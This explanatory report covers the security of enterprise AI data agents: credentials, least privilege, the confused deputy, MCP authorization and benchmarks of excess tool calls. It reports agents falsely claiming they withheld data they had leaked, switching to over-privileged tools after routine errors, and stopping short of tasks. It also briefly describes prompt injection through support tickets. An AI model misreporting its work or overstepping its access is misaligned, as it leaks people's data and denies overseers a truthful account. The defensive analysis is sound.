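# Security of AI agents that answer plain-language questions by calling APIs across several data sets

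## How a plain-language question becomes calls to several data systems

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and makes calls to other systems to complete a request. Companies have begun to use agents to answer questions about their own data. An employee types a question in ordinary language, and the agent works out which databases and services hold the relevant facts, queries them, and writes a single answer from the results. Choosing and querying the data is hard to secure because an agent that serves a whole company can often reach far more data than any one employee is allowed to see, and nobody can fully predict what the language model will choose to fetch.

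OpenAI runs an agent of this kind for its own staff. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a data platform with more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. Employees in engineering, finance, research and other departments ask the agent questions through Slack, a web page or their programming tools. Tang told VentureBeat that a senior leader can combine sales data, engineering metrics and product analytics in one query. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (June 2026) gives the number of tables as 90,000. It explains that the agent finds the relevant tables, writes a query in the database language SQL, runs it, checks the result, and replies with the answer and its reasoning.

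Suppose a company has 40,000 customer accounts, and Ana, a regional sales manager, is allowed to see 120 of them. She asks the company's agent, "Which of my customers are likely to leave, and who looks after them?" The agent can reach five systems. The customer database holds contracts and contacts, and the support tickets hold complaints in the customers' own words. The staff directory lists names and jobs, while the personnel records include salaries, sick leave and appraisals. The data warehouse keeps copies of sales and usage figures from across the company. A good answer would name a dozen of Ana's 120 accounts and the colleague who looks after each one.

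### From question to answer

In Ana's question, "my customers" could mean her 120 accounts or every account in her region's history, and no system has a "likely to leave" column, so the model has to fill these gaps. OpenAI's agent asks when a question is unclear, but if it gets no reply, it uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days when the user gave no dates. A wrong default about whose customers Ana means is more serious than one about dates, because it opens other managers' accounts rather than just spoiling a chart.

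The model turns the question into a plan, which Ana may never see. The plan is to list the accounts, look for warning signs such as falling usage and angry tickets, and then find the colleague responsible for each account. Very different plans can give Ana the same list. One starts with her 120 accounts and looks up each one. Another has the warehouse score all 40,000 accounts and discards the 39,880 that aren't hers at the end.

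The model then picks its tools. A tool is an operation that developers offer to the agent, usually a wrapper around one or more API calls. An API call is a structured request from one program to another, with a named operation and argument values. The staff directory and the personnel records both look suitable for answering "who looks after them", but only the personnel records also contain salaries. OpenAI's team found that its agent was less reliable when it had the full set of overlapping tools, so the team restricted some and merged others. Removing a tool also helps security, because the agent can't call it at all (capability gating). But when Ana needs a tool that also covers other people's accounts, limiting the agent to hers requires a decision on each call (per-call authorization).

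The agent next chooses the argument values, which for the customer database might be a region, a list of columns and a maximum number of rows. These values determine how much data comes back, but they also send information to whoever runs the system that receives them. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting calls contained personal data that the tool did not need. When the request was to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's panic attacks. Even with explicit instructions to protect privacy, including examples, 36% to 76% of calls still contained unnecessary information. Li and Xu wrote every request to include personal information, and the models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current business agent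 sends unnecessary personal data. They do show that a call can leak personal data before any results come back.

Up to this point the model has only produced text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own"; ordinary code runs the requested operation and returns the result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, gives these requests a common format. In a sample call that the Model Context Protocol project (2026) published in July, the tool is named "search" and its only argument is "otters". The sample also includes the name and version of the calling program, but nothing that identifies a person.

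A credential is a secret, such as a key or token, that proves to a system who is calling. The code around the model usually attaches it to the call, and the choice of credential largely determines how much damage a bad plan can do. Suppose the agent uses a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and that account may read all 40,000 customer records. The database will then return any of them, whoever typed the question. With delegated access, the agent acts for Ana and is limited by her permissions, so even a careless request for the whole table returns only 120 rows. OpenAI's agent uses delegated access, and its users can query only the tables they already have permission to see. MCP has its own authorization rules for how an agent obtains a credential.

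The receiving system checks the call's credential and returns records, which are added to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. Any of those records can then appear in the arguments of a later call or in the answer. Outsiders wrote some of these records. For example, a support ticket contains whatever the customer typed.

The agent often repeats these steps. If a result looks wrong, OpenAI's agent looks for the cause and tries another approach. If the user lacks access to a table, it says so or uses datasets the user is allowed to read. Retrying does little harm with delegated access, because the user's permissions apply to every attempt. But an agent that retries in the same way with a broad service account could get around a refusal from the customer database by finding a copy of the data in the warehouse.

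Once the agent has enough data, it combines the results. Xu and colleagues list mistakes at this stage that "can silently invalidate results", including joins that match many records to many others. In Ana's case, a join on company name instead of account number could put another manager's customer on her list. Correct joins are also risky, because facts that Ana is allowed to see separately can reveal more when combined (aggregation). If Ana asked in a shared Slack channel, other people may see the answer too. The agent may also keep some information in memory. OpenAI's agent, for example, offers to save corrections for later use, either for one person or for everyone.

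### What a filter on the answer misses

*Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of data agents, describes how data can leak through queries, intermediate results and memory as well as the final answer (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026). A filter that only blocks answers containing facts Ana may not see would miss these other leaks. Under the plan that scores all 40,000 accounts, Ana's list passes the filter, but data on 39,880 other accounts has already left the warehouse and may sit in the agent's logs.

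In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) compared leaks in final answers with leaks inside systems where one agent coordinates several others. They wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, marked the few sensitive fields that each task required, and counted any other sensitive field as a leak wherever it appeared. Final answers leaked in 27.2% of runs, messages between agents in 68.8%, and shared memory in 46.7%. Overall, 68.9% of runs leaked in at least one of these places. In 41.7% of all runs, or about three in five of those that leaked, the final answer contained no leak, so an auditor who read only the answers would miss the problem.

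Under this strict definition, a diagnosis that passes between agents inside the same hospital system counts as a leak even if no human reads it, though a security engineer might prefer to call that exposure. The models were again from 2024. Splitting the work among agents reduced leaks in the final answers (a single agent leaked in 43.2% of its answers), so a company that tested only answers would have concluded that the multi-agent design was safer.

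An agent with memory can leak information some time after storing it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography and stores them in a shared knowledge base. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent summarizes those methods, and the summary may reveal unpublished work.

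Such exposure does not always cause damage. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) filled an agent's memory with 763 past logins from many users of a simulated set of apps. The memory search returned somebody else's credential for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, yet the agents rarely used it. When the researchers left out the user's own credential and presented a single foreign one as the user's record, the agents used it in 80% to 94% of runs. Writing the owner's name into the stored note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, but each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory was clean. The missing label seems to explain most of the harm in that test.

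### Authentication, authorization and two old principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting access to certain information. A company can get the first right and still fail at the second. For example, Ana can log in with her password, and the agent can present a valid key to the customer database, before anything has checked whether account 31,207 is one of hers.

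Two of the design principles in the same paper apply directly to agents. The first, least privilege, holds that a program should have only the access its present task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits agents, which make errors nobody can foresee. It is harder to apply now than it was in 1975. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions once, whereas an agent's job changes with each user request. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in a software project, so the agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions.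 To answer Ana's question, the agent needs to read 120 accounts and some names from the directory. Her next question may require less access or different access, and somebody has to work out which from the wording of her question.

Complete mediation, the other principle, requires the system to check every access to every object. To do this, the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Complete mediation also makes stored decisions suspect. If Ana moves to another region on Monday, a permission that the agent stored on Friday is wrong. In practice, complete mediation requires an enforcement point, a component that every call must pass through and that can block any call.

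The model itself is a poor place to enforce rules. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to look for. Nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a rule, and a model may break a rule even after stating it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the record of a refund request from simulated office work that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea used to test agents. The agent noted that it must not tell the customer about the internal risk flags on the account, but it included the flags in its message to the customer and then reported that it had not revealed them.

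That is a reason to put the check in ordinary code outside the model, though such code can judge a call only by what the call contains. When an agent works by mouse clicks and keystrokes, each action carries too little meaning to write a sensible rule about. An API call with a named operation and explicit argument values gives the code much more information to check.

### The confused deputy

Even a system that checks every access can go wrong if it checks the wrong party's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a story Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in that directory, so staff gave it permission to write to every file there, including the one that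 held the company's billing information. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission and let it write to the file, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to put debugging output in the system directory, but some users might legitimately need to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until the compiler received the licence. From then on, the compiler had authority from both its user and its licence, and it could not specify which one to use for which file. A program with wide authority, like this compiler,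 is a confused deputy when someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them.

Tymshare's first remedy let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets. The user gives the compiler a ticket instead of a file name, and the ticket identifies the file and permits writing to it. A user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it to give the compiler.

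An agent with a service account has the same problem as the compiler. If Ana mistypes an account number, the agent passes it on, and the database recognizes the service account and returns another manager's contract. Delegated access removes the second source of authority from that call, much as Hardy's ticket does. The agent's problem is worse in one respect, because the compiler sent its debugging output only to a file that its user had named. The model infers its targets from a vague sentence and can also take them from text it has read along the way, so an agent can misuse its authority even when no user has pointed it at the wrong record.

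### Four sources of harm

A customer's contract can reach the wrong person through Ana's agent in four ways, and a control that stops one of them may not stop another.

A thief who steals the service account's key can call the customer database directly, bypassing any rule that exists only inside the agent. The loss depends on how much data the stolen credential can reach and how long it stays valid. A token limited to Ana's accounts for an hour exposes 120 customers for that hour, while the service account's key exposes 40,000 until somebody revokes it.

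An outsider can do damage without an account at the company. A customer might write a support ticket with a sentence phrased as a command, and the model might treat it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Delegated access limits the damage but does not prevent it, because Ana may be entitled to make the resulting call herself. Developers also cannot have the agent ignore all direction from what it reads because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a tool's documentation has to change the agent's behaviour too.

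Users may also ask for data they are not allowed to see. Ana could ask for a colleague's salary, or keep asking for another region's accounts after being refused. In one task that Baek and colleagues report, a simulated customer with a late laptop order kept demanding the supplier's identity and prices, which the agent had no permission to share. In the Singapore institute's runs, two of the three agents handled the order inquiry perfectly but broke at least one safety criterion every time, while the third met all of them in every run. If a company had relied on the model to refuse, its protection would have depended on which model it bought. Removing the agent's access to supplier records would not have been a simple fix, because checking on the delivery involved those records.

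An agent can overstep its task even when there is no thief, planted text or prying user. The two institutes set 12 routine tasks, and between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute. The agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in every set of runs, so the typical failure was one or two slips in otherwise competent work. They were good at recognizing passwords and API keys but did worse with facts that were harmless in one place and sensitive in another. When asked to write public help pages from internal support tickets, some agents copied in customer information that they should have made anonymous.

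## Calls that fetch more than the question needs

An agent can fetch too much data even when nobody is attacking it. With Ana's question, this could happen in three ways. The agent might call a tool it doesn't need, such as one for personnel records when the staff directory already lists who looks after each account. It might choose a more powerful tool than necessary, such as an administrator's export of the whole customer database when a lookup by account manager would do. Or it might call the right tool but leave out the filter for Ana's accounts, and get back 40,000 records instead of 120.

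Researchers have built benchmarks for agents' use of tools that are unnecessary or more powerful than the task requires. They have measured overbroad queries only indirectly, although a single missing filter can expose more data than several extra calls.

### Unnecessary tools

In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 720 requests in eight domains: banking, healthcare, online shopping, email and calendars, human resources, smart homes, travel and social media. The agent has six tools in each domain, and each tool returns a different set of personal data. When a bank customer asks for their checking account balance, the agent needs only one of these tools. The other five return the savings balance, transactions, cards, registered payees and full account details, including the customer's address and part of their social security number.

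The researchers fixed the correct set of tools before running any model. For each of 240 requests, two annotators independently wrote down the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the user's literal words. If two sets of the same size would do, they chose the one that touched fewer categories of personal data. They disagreed on 22 requests, and the team adopted the stricter reading each time. Each request was then paraphrased into precise, moderately specific and vague versions, all with the same minimal set.

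The main measure, the Scope Inflation Ratio, is the number of tools the agent called divided by the number it needed. Suppose Ana's question needs three calls: the customer database for her accounts, the support tickets for complaints, and the staff directory for her colleagues' names. If the agent also gets usage figures from the data warehouse and opens the personnel records, it has made five calls, and the ratio is 5/3, or 1.67. An agent that opened the personnel records but skipped the support tickets would score 3/3, or 1, despite both mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues also report the share of needed tools that the agent called. They call this task completion, but it doesn't measure whether the arguments were right or whether the results answered the question.

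All seven models had an average ratio above 1. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest, at 1.18, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro the highest, at 2.39. The other five, from the Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, scored between 1.50 and 1.96. On average, the agents made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. DeepSeek-v3's ratio was low partly because it called only 80% of the tools it needed. GLM-5.2 called 98% of the needed tools, with a ratio of 1.96. The team ran the tests between June and August 2026 and included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

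Vague wording made the biggest difference. Agents called almost exactly the right number of tools for precise requests, but about 2.7 times as many as they needed for vague ones. When one user asked for an update on their finances, the agent called five tools, though the annotators judged that only the checking balance was needed. That standard is strict, because many people who asked that question would expect to hear about their savings too.

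Agents also called more unnecessary tools when they had more to choose from. The average ratio rose as the number of tools went from four to 24, then levelled off at about 2. Most of the added tools came from unrelated domains. When the researchers instead added tools from the same domain and left out the precise requests, two models reached a ratio of 3.60 with ten tools and about 4.2 with 15 or 20. A company with many overlapping datasets is more like this second test. The models also tended to choose the same unnecessary tools, usually ones whose descriptions resembled the request. Ana's agent is therefore more likely to open the personnel records by mistake than the building's door logs.

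### Why an agent makes the extra call

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of expected loss. Let θ be the probability that the request needs a certain tool. If the agent calls the tool, the expected loss is (1 − θ) times the loss from an unneeded call. If it doesn't, the expected loss is θ times the loss from omitting a needed call. Let r be the loss from omitting a needed call divided by the loss from making an unneeded one. Calling the tool then has the lower expected loss whenever θ is greater than 1/(1 + r).

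With r = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. Suppose there is a 30% chance that answering Ana's question requires the personnel records, and that an unneeded call has a loss of 1. Opening the records has an expected loss of 0.7, and leaving them closed has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The agent therefore opens them, although it won't need them in seven out of ten such cases. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5 and the agent would leave the records closed.

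This also explains the effect of vague wording. A precise request makes one or two tools very likely and the rest very unlikely, while a vague one gives many tools a middling probability, so most of them pass a low threshold. The explanation also fits the finding that making the models' output more or less random did not measurably change the ratio. But the researchers fitted the threshold model to their results afterwards, and they present it as an interpretation, not a description of what happens inside a language model.

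The formula uses the same r for every tool, which is a poor assumption for a company. An unnecessary look at the staff directory does almost no harm, but an unnecessary look at someone's sick leave breaches their privacy. If the company decided that opening a personnel record for no reason was four times as bad as missing one that Ana needed, r would be 1/4 and the threshold would be 0.8. The agent would then open the records only when it was fairly sure the question required them.

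### Prompts, permission lists and self-filtering

The researchers tried five changes to the prompt. This table gives the averages for all seven models.

| Condition | Tools called ÷ tools needed | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.72 | 93% |
| Exact list of permitted tools | 0.96 | 95% |
| "Only do what the user explicitly asked" | 1.42 | 89% |
| "Access the minimum data necessary" | 1.18 | 86% |
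| "State what the user is asking for, then act" | 1.74 | 96% |
| "Ask a question if the request is ambiguous" | 1.09 | 74% |

Telling the agent to use the minimum data removed most of the excess, but it also made the agent miss more of the tools it needed. Restating the request did not help, which suggests that the agents had mostly understood it. The test did not fairly measure the instruction to ask a question, because no user was there to reply and an agent that asked was scored as having called no tools. Asking would probably do better in a workplace, where the user can answer in a few seconds.

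The exact list was the only change that cut excess calls without losing needed ones. But the researchers could write it only because they already knew the right answer for each request. When they added unneeded tools to the list, excess calls grew roughly in proportion. A general list of tools for sales managers would therefore do little to stop unnecessary calls to the tools on it. Deriving a narrower list from each task is a separate problem.

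Zhang and colleagues also tested SelfAudit, a method that needs no list. Before the agent makes any calls, it lists the tools it plans to use, matches each one to words in the request, and removes any tool it can't justify. They tried it on four models that often made excess calls, using only the moderate and vague requests. The ratio fell from 2.28 to 1.68, and the amount of personal data exposed by excess calls fell by 43%. The agents also called fewer of the tools they needed, 89% instead of 94%.

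Removing tools from the plan accounted for most of the reduction in the ratio. When the agents only had to justify their choices, the ratio rose to 2.42, while removing tools without the written justifications lowered it to 1.74. Even a one-sentence instruction to call only strictly required tools cut the ratio by 24%.

SelfAudit is weakest on vague requests, because loose wording can justify many unneeded calls. When a user asked for the latest on their social media, Kimi-K2.7-Code kept four of its five planned tools, including private messages, because "latest" could include the latest messages. Ana's phrase "who looks after them" could similarly justify opening the personnel records. DeepSeek-v3 called more tools with SelfAudit than without it, and its ratio rose by 24%. Because the same model makes and reviews the plan, SelfAudit can reduce excess calls but can't guarantee a limit the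 way a rule enforced outside the model can.

### Needlessly powerful tools

Even an agent that makes only one call can use more access than it needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to measure this. Each of its 544 scenarios has six tools that can complete the task. Three are ordinary, and three carry extra risk, for example because they reach more data, need administrator rights or skip a safety check. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal HR system or write directly to the employee database, bypassing the usual checks.

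The agent gets up to five turns. The ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. A run counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the 99 scenarios where the powerful tools exposed more data than the task needed, the rate ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

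Harmless failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios. It switched to a powerful tool in 13 more scenarios after trying one ordinary tool, and in another 35 after trying two. If the customer database timed out twice, such an agent might turn to the administrator's export, even though a third ordinary lookup might have worked.

Ordinary safety training did not fix this. When Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged tool use worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities. However, the training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the gain could be smaller with a company's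 real tools.

### Showing the agent how powerful each tool is

A simpler remedy is to tell the agent how much power each tool has. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in October on eight models, using all 544 scenarios. They labelled each tool "read", "write" or "administer" and gave it a cost from 1 to 10, but did not enforce the labels. On Qwen3.5-397B, the rate of over-privileged use fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. It also fell on the other models except Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it started at 1.5% and barely changed. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time did not reduce the rate on any model.

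Much of this improvement came from agents delaying their use of powerful tools rather than avoiding it. ToolPrivBench does not penalize an agent for using a powerful tool after it has tried each ordinary tool, even though every ordinary tool works on the second attempt. When Parkinson and colleagues counted any use of a powerful tool, the rate without labels rose from 18.0% to 87.3% for Kimi K2.5 and from 5.7% to 16.0% for GPT-5.2. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B's early use of powerful tools fell by 19.3 percentage points, but its later use rose by 15.1 points.

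The labels worked better alongside an instruction to use the minimum permissions and retry at the same level after an error. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without any powerful tool, compared with 18.8% with neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely overreached in any condition, but with neither aid it completed only 19.9% of scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which would leave Ana without an answer.

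Fixing the errors may do more than either remedy. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios when no tools failed and in 70.4% when some did. Ordinary code could retry a call after a temporary error, before the error reaches the model, so that the model is less likely to try another tool. The researchers did not test retries, and they ran only the three smallest models without tool failures.

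The newest commercial models tested in both studies were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Parkinson and colleagues used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to draft the labels but did not test it as an agent. The rates are therefore better evidence of what causes the problem than of how often current agents have it.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose backing the labels with a budget. They describe an agent that uses a broad access token to connect to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Summarizing the open issues in one project takes two read-only tools, but the token gives the agent about 40 tools in every project its user can reach. Under the proposal, the agent would start with a small set of permissions and borrow others for a limited time. Each borrowed permission would use some of the budget every minute, and the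 agent would see how much before choosing.

In one paper's example, an agent has to repair a failing build. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 units of the agent's budget a minute, and permission to read and write uses 12. Borrowing read-and-write permission for 20 minutes at the start would use 240 units. If the agent reads first, asks to write only once it understands the fault, and returns both permissions when it has finished, it uses 93. When the budget runs out, a separate component withdraws everything the agent has borrowed, whatever the model does.

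These figures come from an illustrative simulation that used prices the researchers chose. The October experiment tested visible costs but not the budget. The scheme would do less for Ana than for a programmer, because all five of her agent's calls only read data. Reading 120 customer records would cost the same as reading 40,000 unless the company had defined the two sets as separate resources.

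### The right tool with too broad a query

Suppose Ana's agent makes exactly the three calls it needs and uses the least powerful tool each time, but its query to the customer database has no filter for her accounts. It would get a perfect ratio of 1 on OverAct and show no faults on ToolPrivBench. If the agent uses a service account, the query would still return 39,880 records that Ana isn't allowed to see.

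Researchers who study translating questions into SQL have catalogued the errors that can make a query return too much data. *ErrorLLM* (2026) includes a category for queries missing a necessary condition, such as the filter for Ana's accounts. *SQL-of-Thought* (2025) lists unneeded tables, missing joins and joins of the wrong type. A join matches rows from two tables. If the agent joins the full customer table to a list of Ana's accounts, one type of join returns only her 120 customers, while another returns all 40,000 and leaves a blank beside those that aren't hers.

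Some of these errors come from the question itself. *PremiseSQL* (2026) distinguishes ambiguously worded questions from questions that omit a constraint the query needs. Ana's "my customers" is ambiguously worded.

An overbroad query is hard to notice because it runs without an error. As *TAHOE* (2026) explains, a database rejects a query with invalid syntax, but it accepts one with the wrong filter and returns the wrong data. Finding the mistake requires a known correct answer or a person who checks, and Ana may see no sign of it in her finished list.

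*Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often models select the wrong rows. The team tested 13 models on 52 questions about a database of objects in the sky. One of the best, Claude Opus 4.6, returned exactly the right rows 97% of the time for simple questions, 44% for medium ones and 59% for hard ones. There were only ten medium and ten hard questions, which may be why it scored lower on the medium ones. Both missing and extra rows counted as errors, so the figures don't show how often the model fetched too much.

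The database stops any query after two minutes. Estévez and colleagues found that a model could hit this limit by leaving out a condition that kept the request small. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's failed queries timed out. The limit was there for performance, but it also capped how much an overly broad query could fetch. The team did not count extra columns as errors because they make little difference to an astronomer, but in a table of employees, an extra column could contain salaries.

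In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2026) took questions from three existing benchmarks, invented plausible job roles for each database, and decided which columns each role could use. This produced 21,502 question-role pairs. For each pair, the model saw the role's permissions and had to write a permitted query or refuse.

GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on the benchmark with the simplest databases, 10.5% on the second and 17.8% on the most complex. Averaged over all the models, violations became more common as the correct query needed more joins. Even when the role's permissions were enough to answer the question, a model could break the rules by using a table or column that the query didn't need.

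Hiding the forbidden columns from the model did not reliably reduce violations. On the second benchmark, it lowered the violation rate of one DeepSeek model from 49.9% to 40.1% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 12.7% to 26.8%. The models often wrote a query using the columns they could see instead of refusing, as they should have, and sometimes guessed the names of hidden columns.

In this test, Fei and colleagues count a violation even when the model should have refused but wrote a query using only permitted columns. The user would then see a wrong answer rather than forbidden data. About 65% of GPT-5-mini's violations were of this kind when it could see all the columns. The researchers also assume that the database will enforce its own permissions. That is true under delegated access, but a broad service account would let the forbidden query through.

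The main benchmark sets permissions by column, not by row. If Ana's role may read customer names and contract dates, a query for those columns in all 40,000 records would pass. Row-level security, where the database returns only the rows she may see, would stop this, but the agent could still fetch all 120 of her accounts when she had asked about one.

### When extra data is useful

One objection to all these measurements is that a good assistant should sometimes look beyond the literal question. In Ana's case, a customer who has stopped using the product is likely to leave, even if they have never complained, so Ana would probably be glad that the agent checked the usage figures. Yet the ratio of 1.67 counts the call for those figures and the call to the personnel records as equally excessive.

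Zhang and colleagues tested their standard by having people judge 340 excess calls from 100 episodes. The judges imagined that they had made the request and said whether they would have wanted the extra call. They did not want 71.2% of the calls, were neutral about 17.0% and wanted 11.8%. After precise requests, they did not want 93.3% and wanted none, though there were only 30 such calls. After vague requests, they did not want 63.9% and wanted 15.6%. The strict standard therefore matches most of the judgments, but it also penalizes some calls that users would have welcomed.

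The judges in the study represented only the person asking, but the interests of the people in the data and the rules on its use also matter. Ana might like to know that a colleague had been on sick leave, because it would explain why nobody had called an unhappy customer. The colleague might object, and the company's rules or data-minimisation law might forbid it.

The company could let the agent freely explore usage figures for Ana's own accounts, since she is allowed to see them and they are relevant to her question, but block the extra call for personnel records unless a request clearly requires it. For cases in between, the agent could answer from the three calls it needs and then offer to look further. Ana would wait a few seconds longer for any extra data she wanted, but the agent would avoid fetching data she didn't need.

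## Whose credentials the agent uses and how far they reach

If Ana's agent omits the filter from its query to the customer database, the credential it uses determines whether it gets 120 records or 40,000. A company can give the agent a service account shared by all users, delegated access under each user's identity, or its own identity that also names the user.

| Credential | Caller the database can identify | What the database can check | Result of a query with no filter |
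|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The agent | Whether the agent may read customer records | 40,000 accounts |
| Delegated access | Ana | Whether Ana may see each account | 120 accounts |
| Agent identity that names the user | The agent, acting for Ana | Whether Ana may see each account and whether this agent may fetch it for her | 120 accounts, or fewer if the agent has limits of its own |

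### Shared accounts, Ana's access and the agent's own identity

A service account takes the least work to set up. A developer creates one account, stores one key, and gives the account enough access to serve everyone who might ask a question. If the agent then gives a manager's contract to the wrong person, the database log is little help in finding out who asked for it, because every query appears under the service account's name. Investigators have to rely on the agent's records instead.

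Service accounts make sense when there is no user to act for. An agent that compiles company-wide sales totals every night could have an account that reads only those totals, so a bad query would expose very little.

Delegated access works only if every system can identify Ana and has the right rules for her. If the data warehouse lets all regional managers read the full sales table, the agent can still fetch all 40,000 accounts in Ana's name. Her permissions may also go well beyond her question. If she can read the sick leave records of the people she manages, her agent can too, and the personnel system may be unable to distinguish a record Ana opened on purpose from one the agent opened by mistake.

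With an agent identity that also names Ana, the personnel system can show her the sick leave when she logs in herself but refuse the same request from the sales agent. A call goes through only if both Ana and the agent have permission. Administrators can disable the agent without locking Ana out, and the logs can record both names. But somebody has to write separate rules for the agent on every system.

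Standards bodies are still working out how to do this. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. It also asked for comments on how to identify an agent and link its actions to the person it acts for, but it set no requirements.

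### How an agent gets a token through MCP

MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give a program limited access to their data without sharing their password. An MCP server is a program that offers a data system's tools to agents, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's software that connects to the server. A separate authorization server checks who the user is and issues access tokens.

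Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* sets out the process in the version of 28 July 2026. Suppose Ana's agent has never used the company's support-ticket server:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The ticket server refuses it and replies with the address of a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts.
2. The client looks up one of those authorization servers, identifies itself, and opens a page in Ana's browser.
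3. Ana logs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends the client a one-time code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every later request to the ticket server.

In the first step, discovery, the agent finds out where to ask for permission. To protect the one-time code, the client creates a random secret and sends only a scrambled version of it at the start. It sends the secret itself when it redeems the code, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.

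The client also has to name the ticket server when it requests authorization and when it requests the token. The authorization server can then issue a token meant only for that server, which is called the token's audience. The ticket server must reject any token with a different audience. Dissanayaka (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that without this restriction, a malicious server that received a user's token could reuse it at another server that trusted the same issuer. The protection depends on the authorization server being able to restrict tokens in this way, but MCP clients must name the server even if it can't.

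Since the July version, when an authorization server's reply names its issuer, the client must also confirm that this is the issuer it expected. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of these ideas is new. MCP mostly applies established OAuth practice to agents, which may deal with many servers and authorization servers at once.

### The ban on passing tokens onward

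If the ticket server needs to call another system, such as a search service that indexes old complaints, it must not forward Ana's token to that system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token issued by the search service's own authorization server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, forwarded tokens can bypass limits and checks that depend on the token audience, and the search service's logs may show the wrong caller.

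The ban on forwarding tokens doesn't determine whose authority the new token carries. The ticket server could check Ana's token correctly and then search the old complaints with a service account that can read every ticket in the company. It would comply with the ban, but only its own code would keep Ana from seeing tickets she isn't allowed to read. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, one system further from Ana. MCP does require servers to keep data from unauthorized parties, but a developer can easily follow the forwarding rule and still violate this requirement.

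Token exchange can close the gap. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard, lets a program send a token it holds to an authorization server and receive a different one for use elsewhere. The ticket server could exchange Ana's token for one that works only at the search service and still names Ana. If the ticket server also proves its own identity, the new token can name both Ana and the program acting for her. The search service could then apply Ana's permissions and record which program made the call. The authorization server can refuse an exchange or issue a token with less access than the original. Token exchange can also pass authority from one agent to another.

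### How permissions build up

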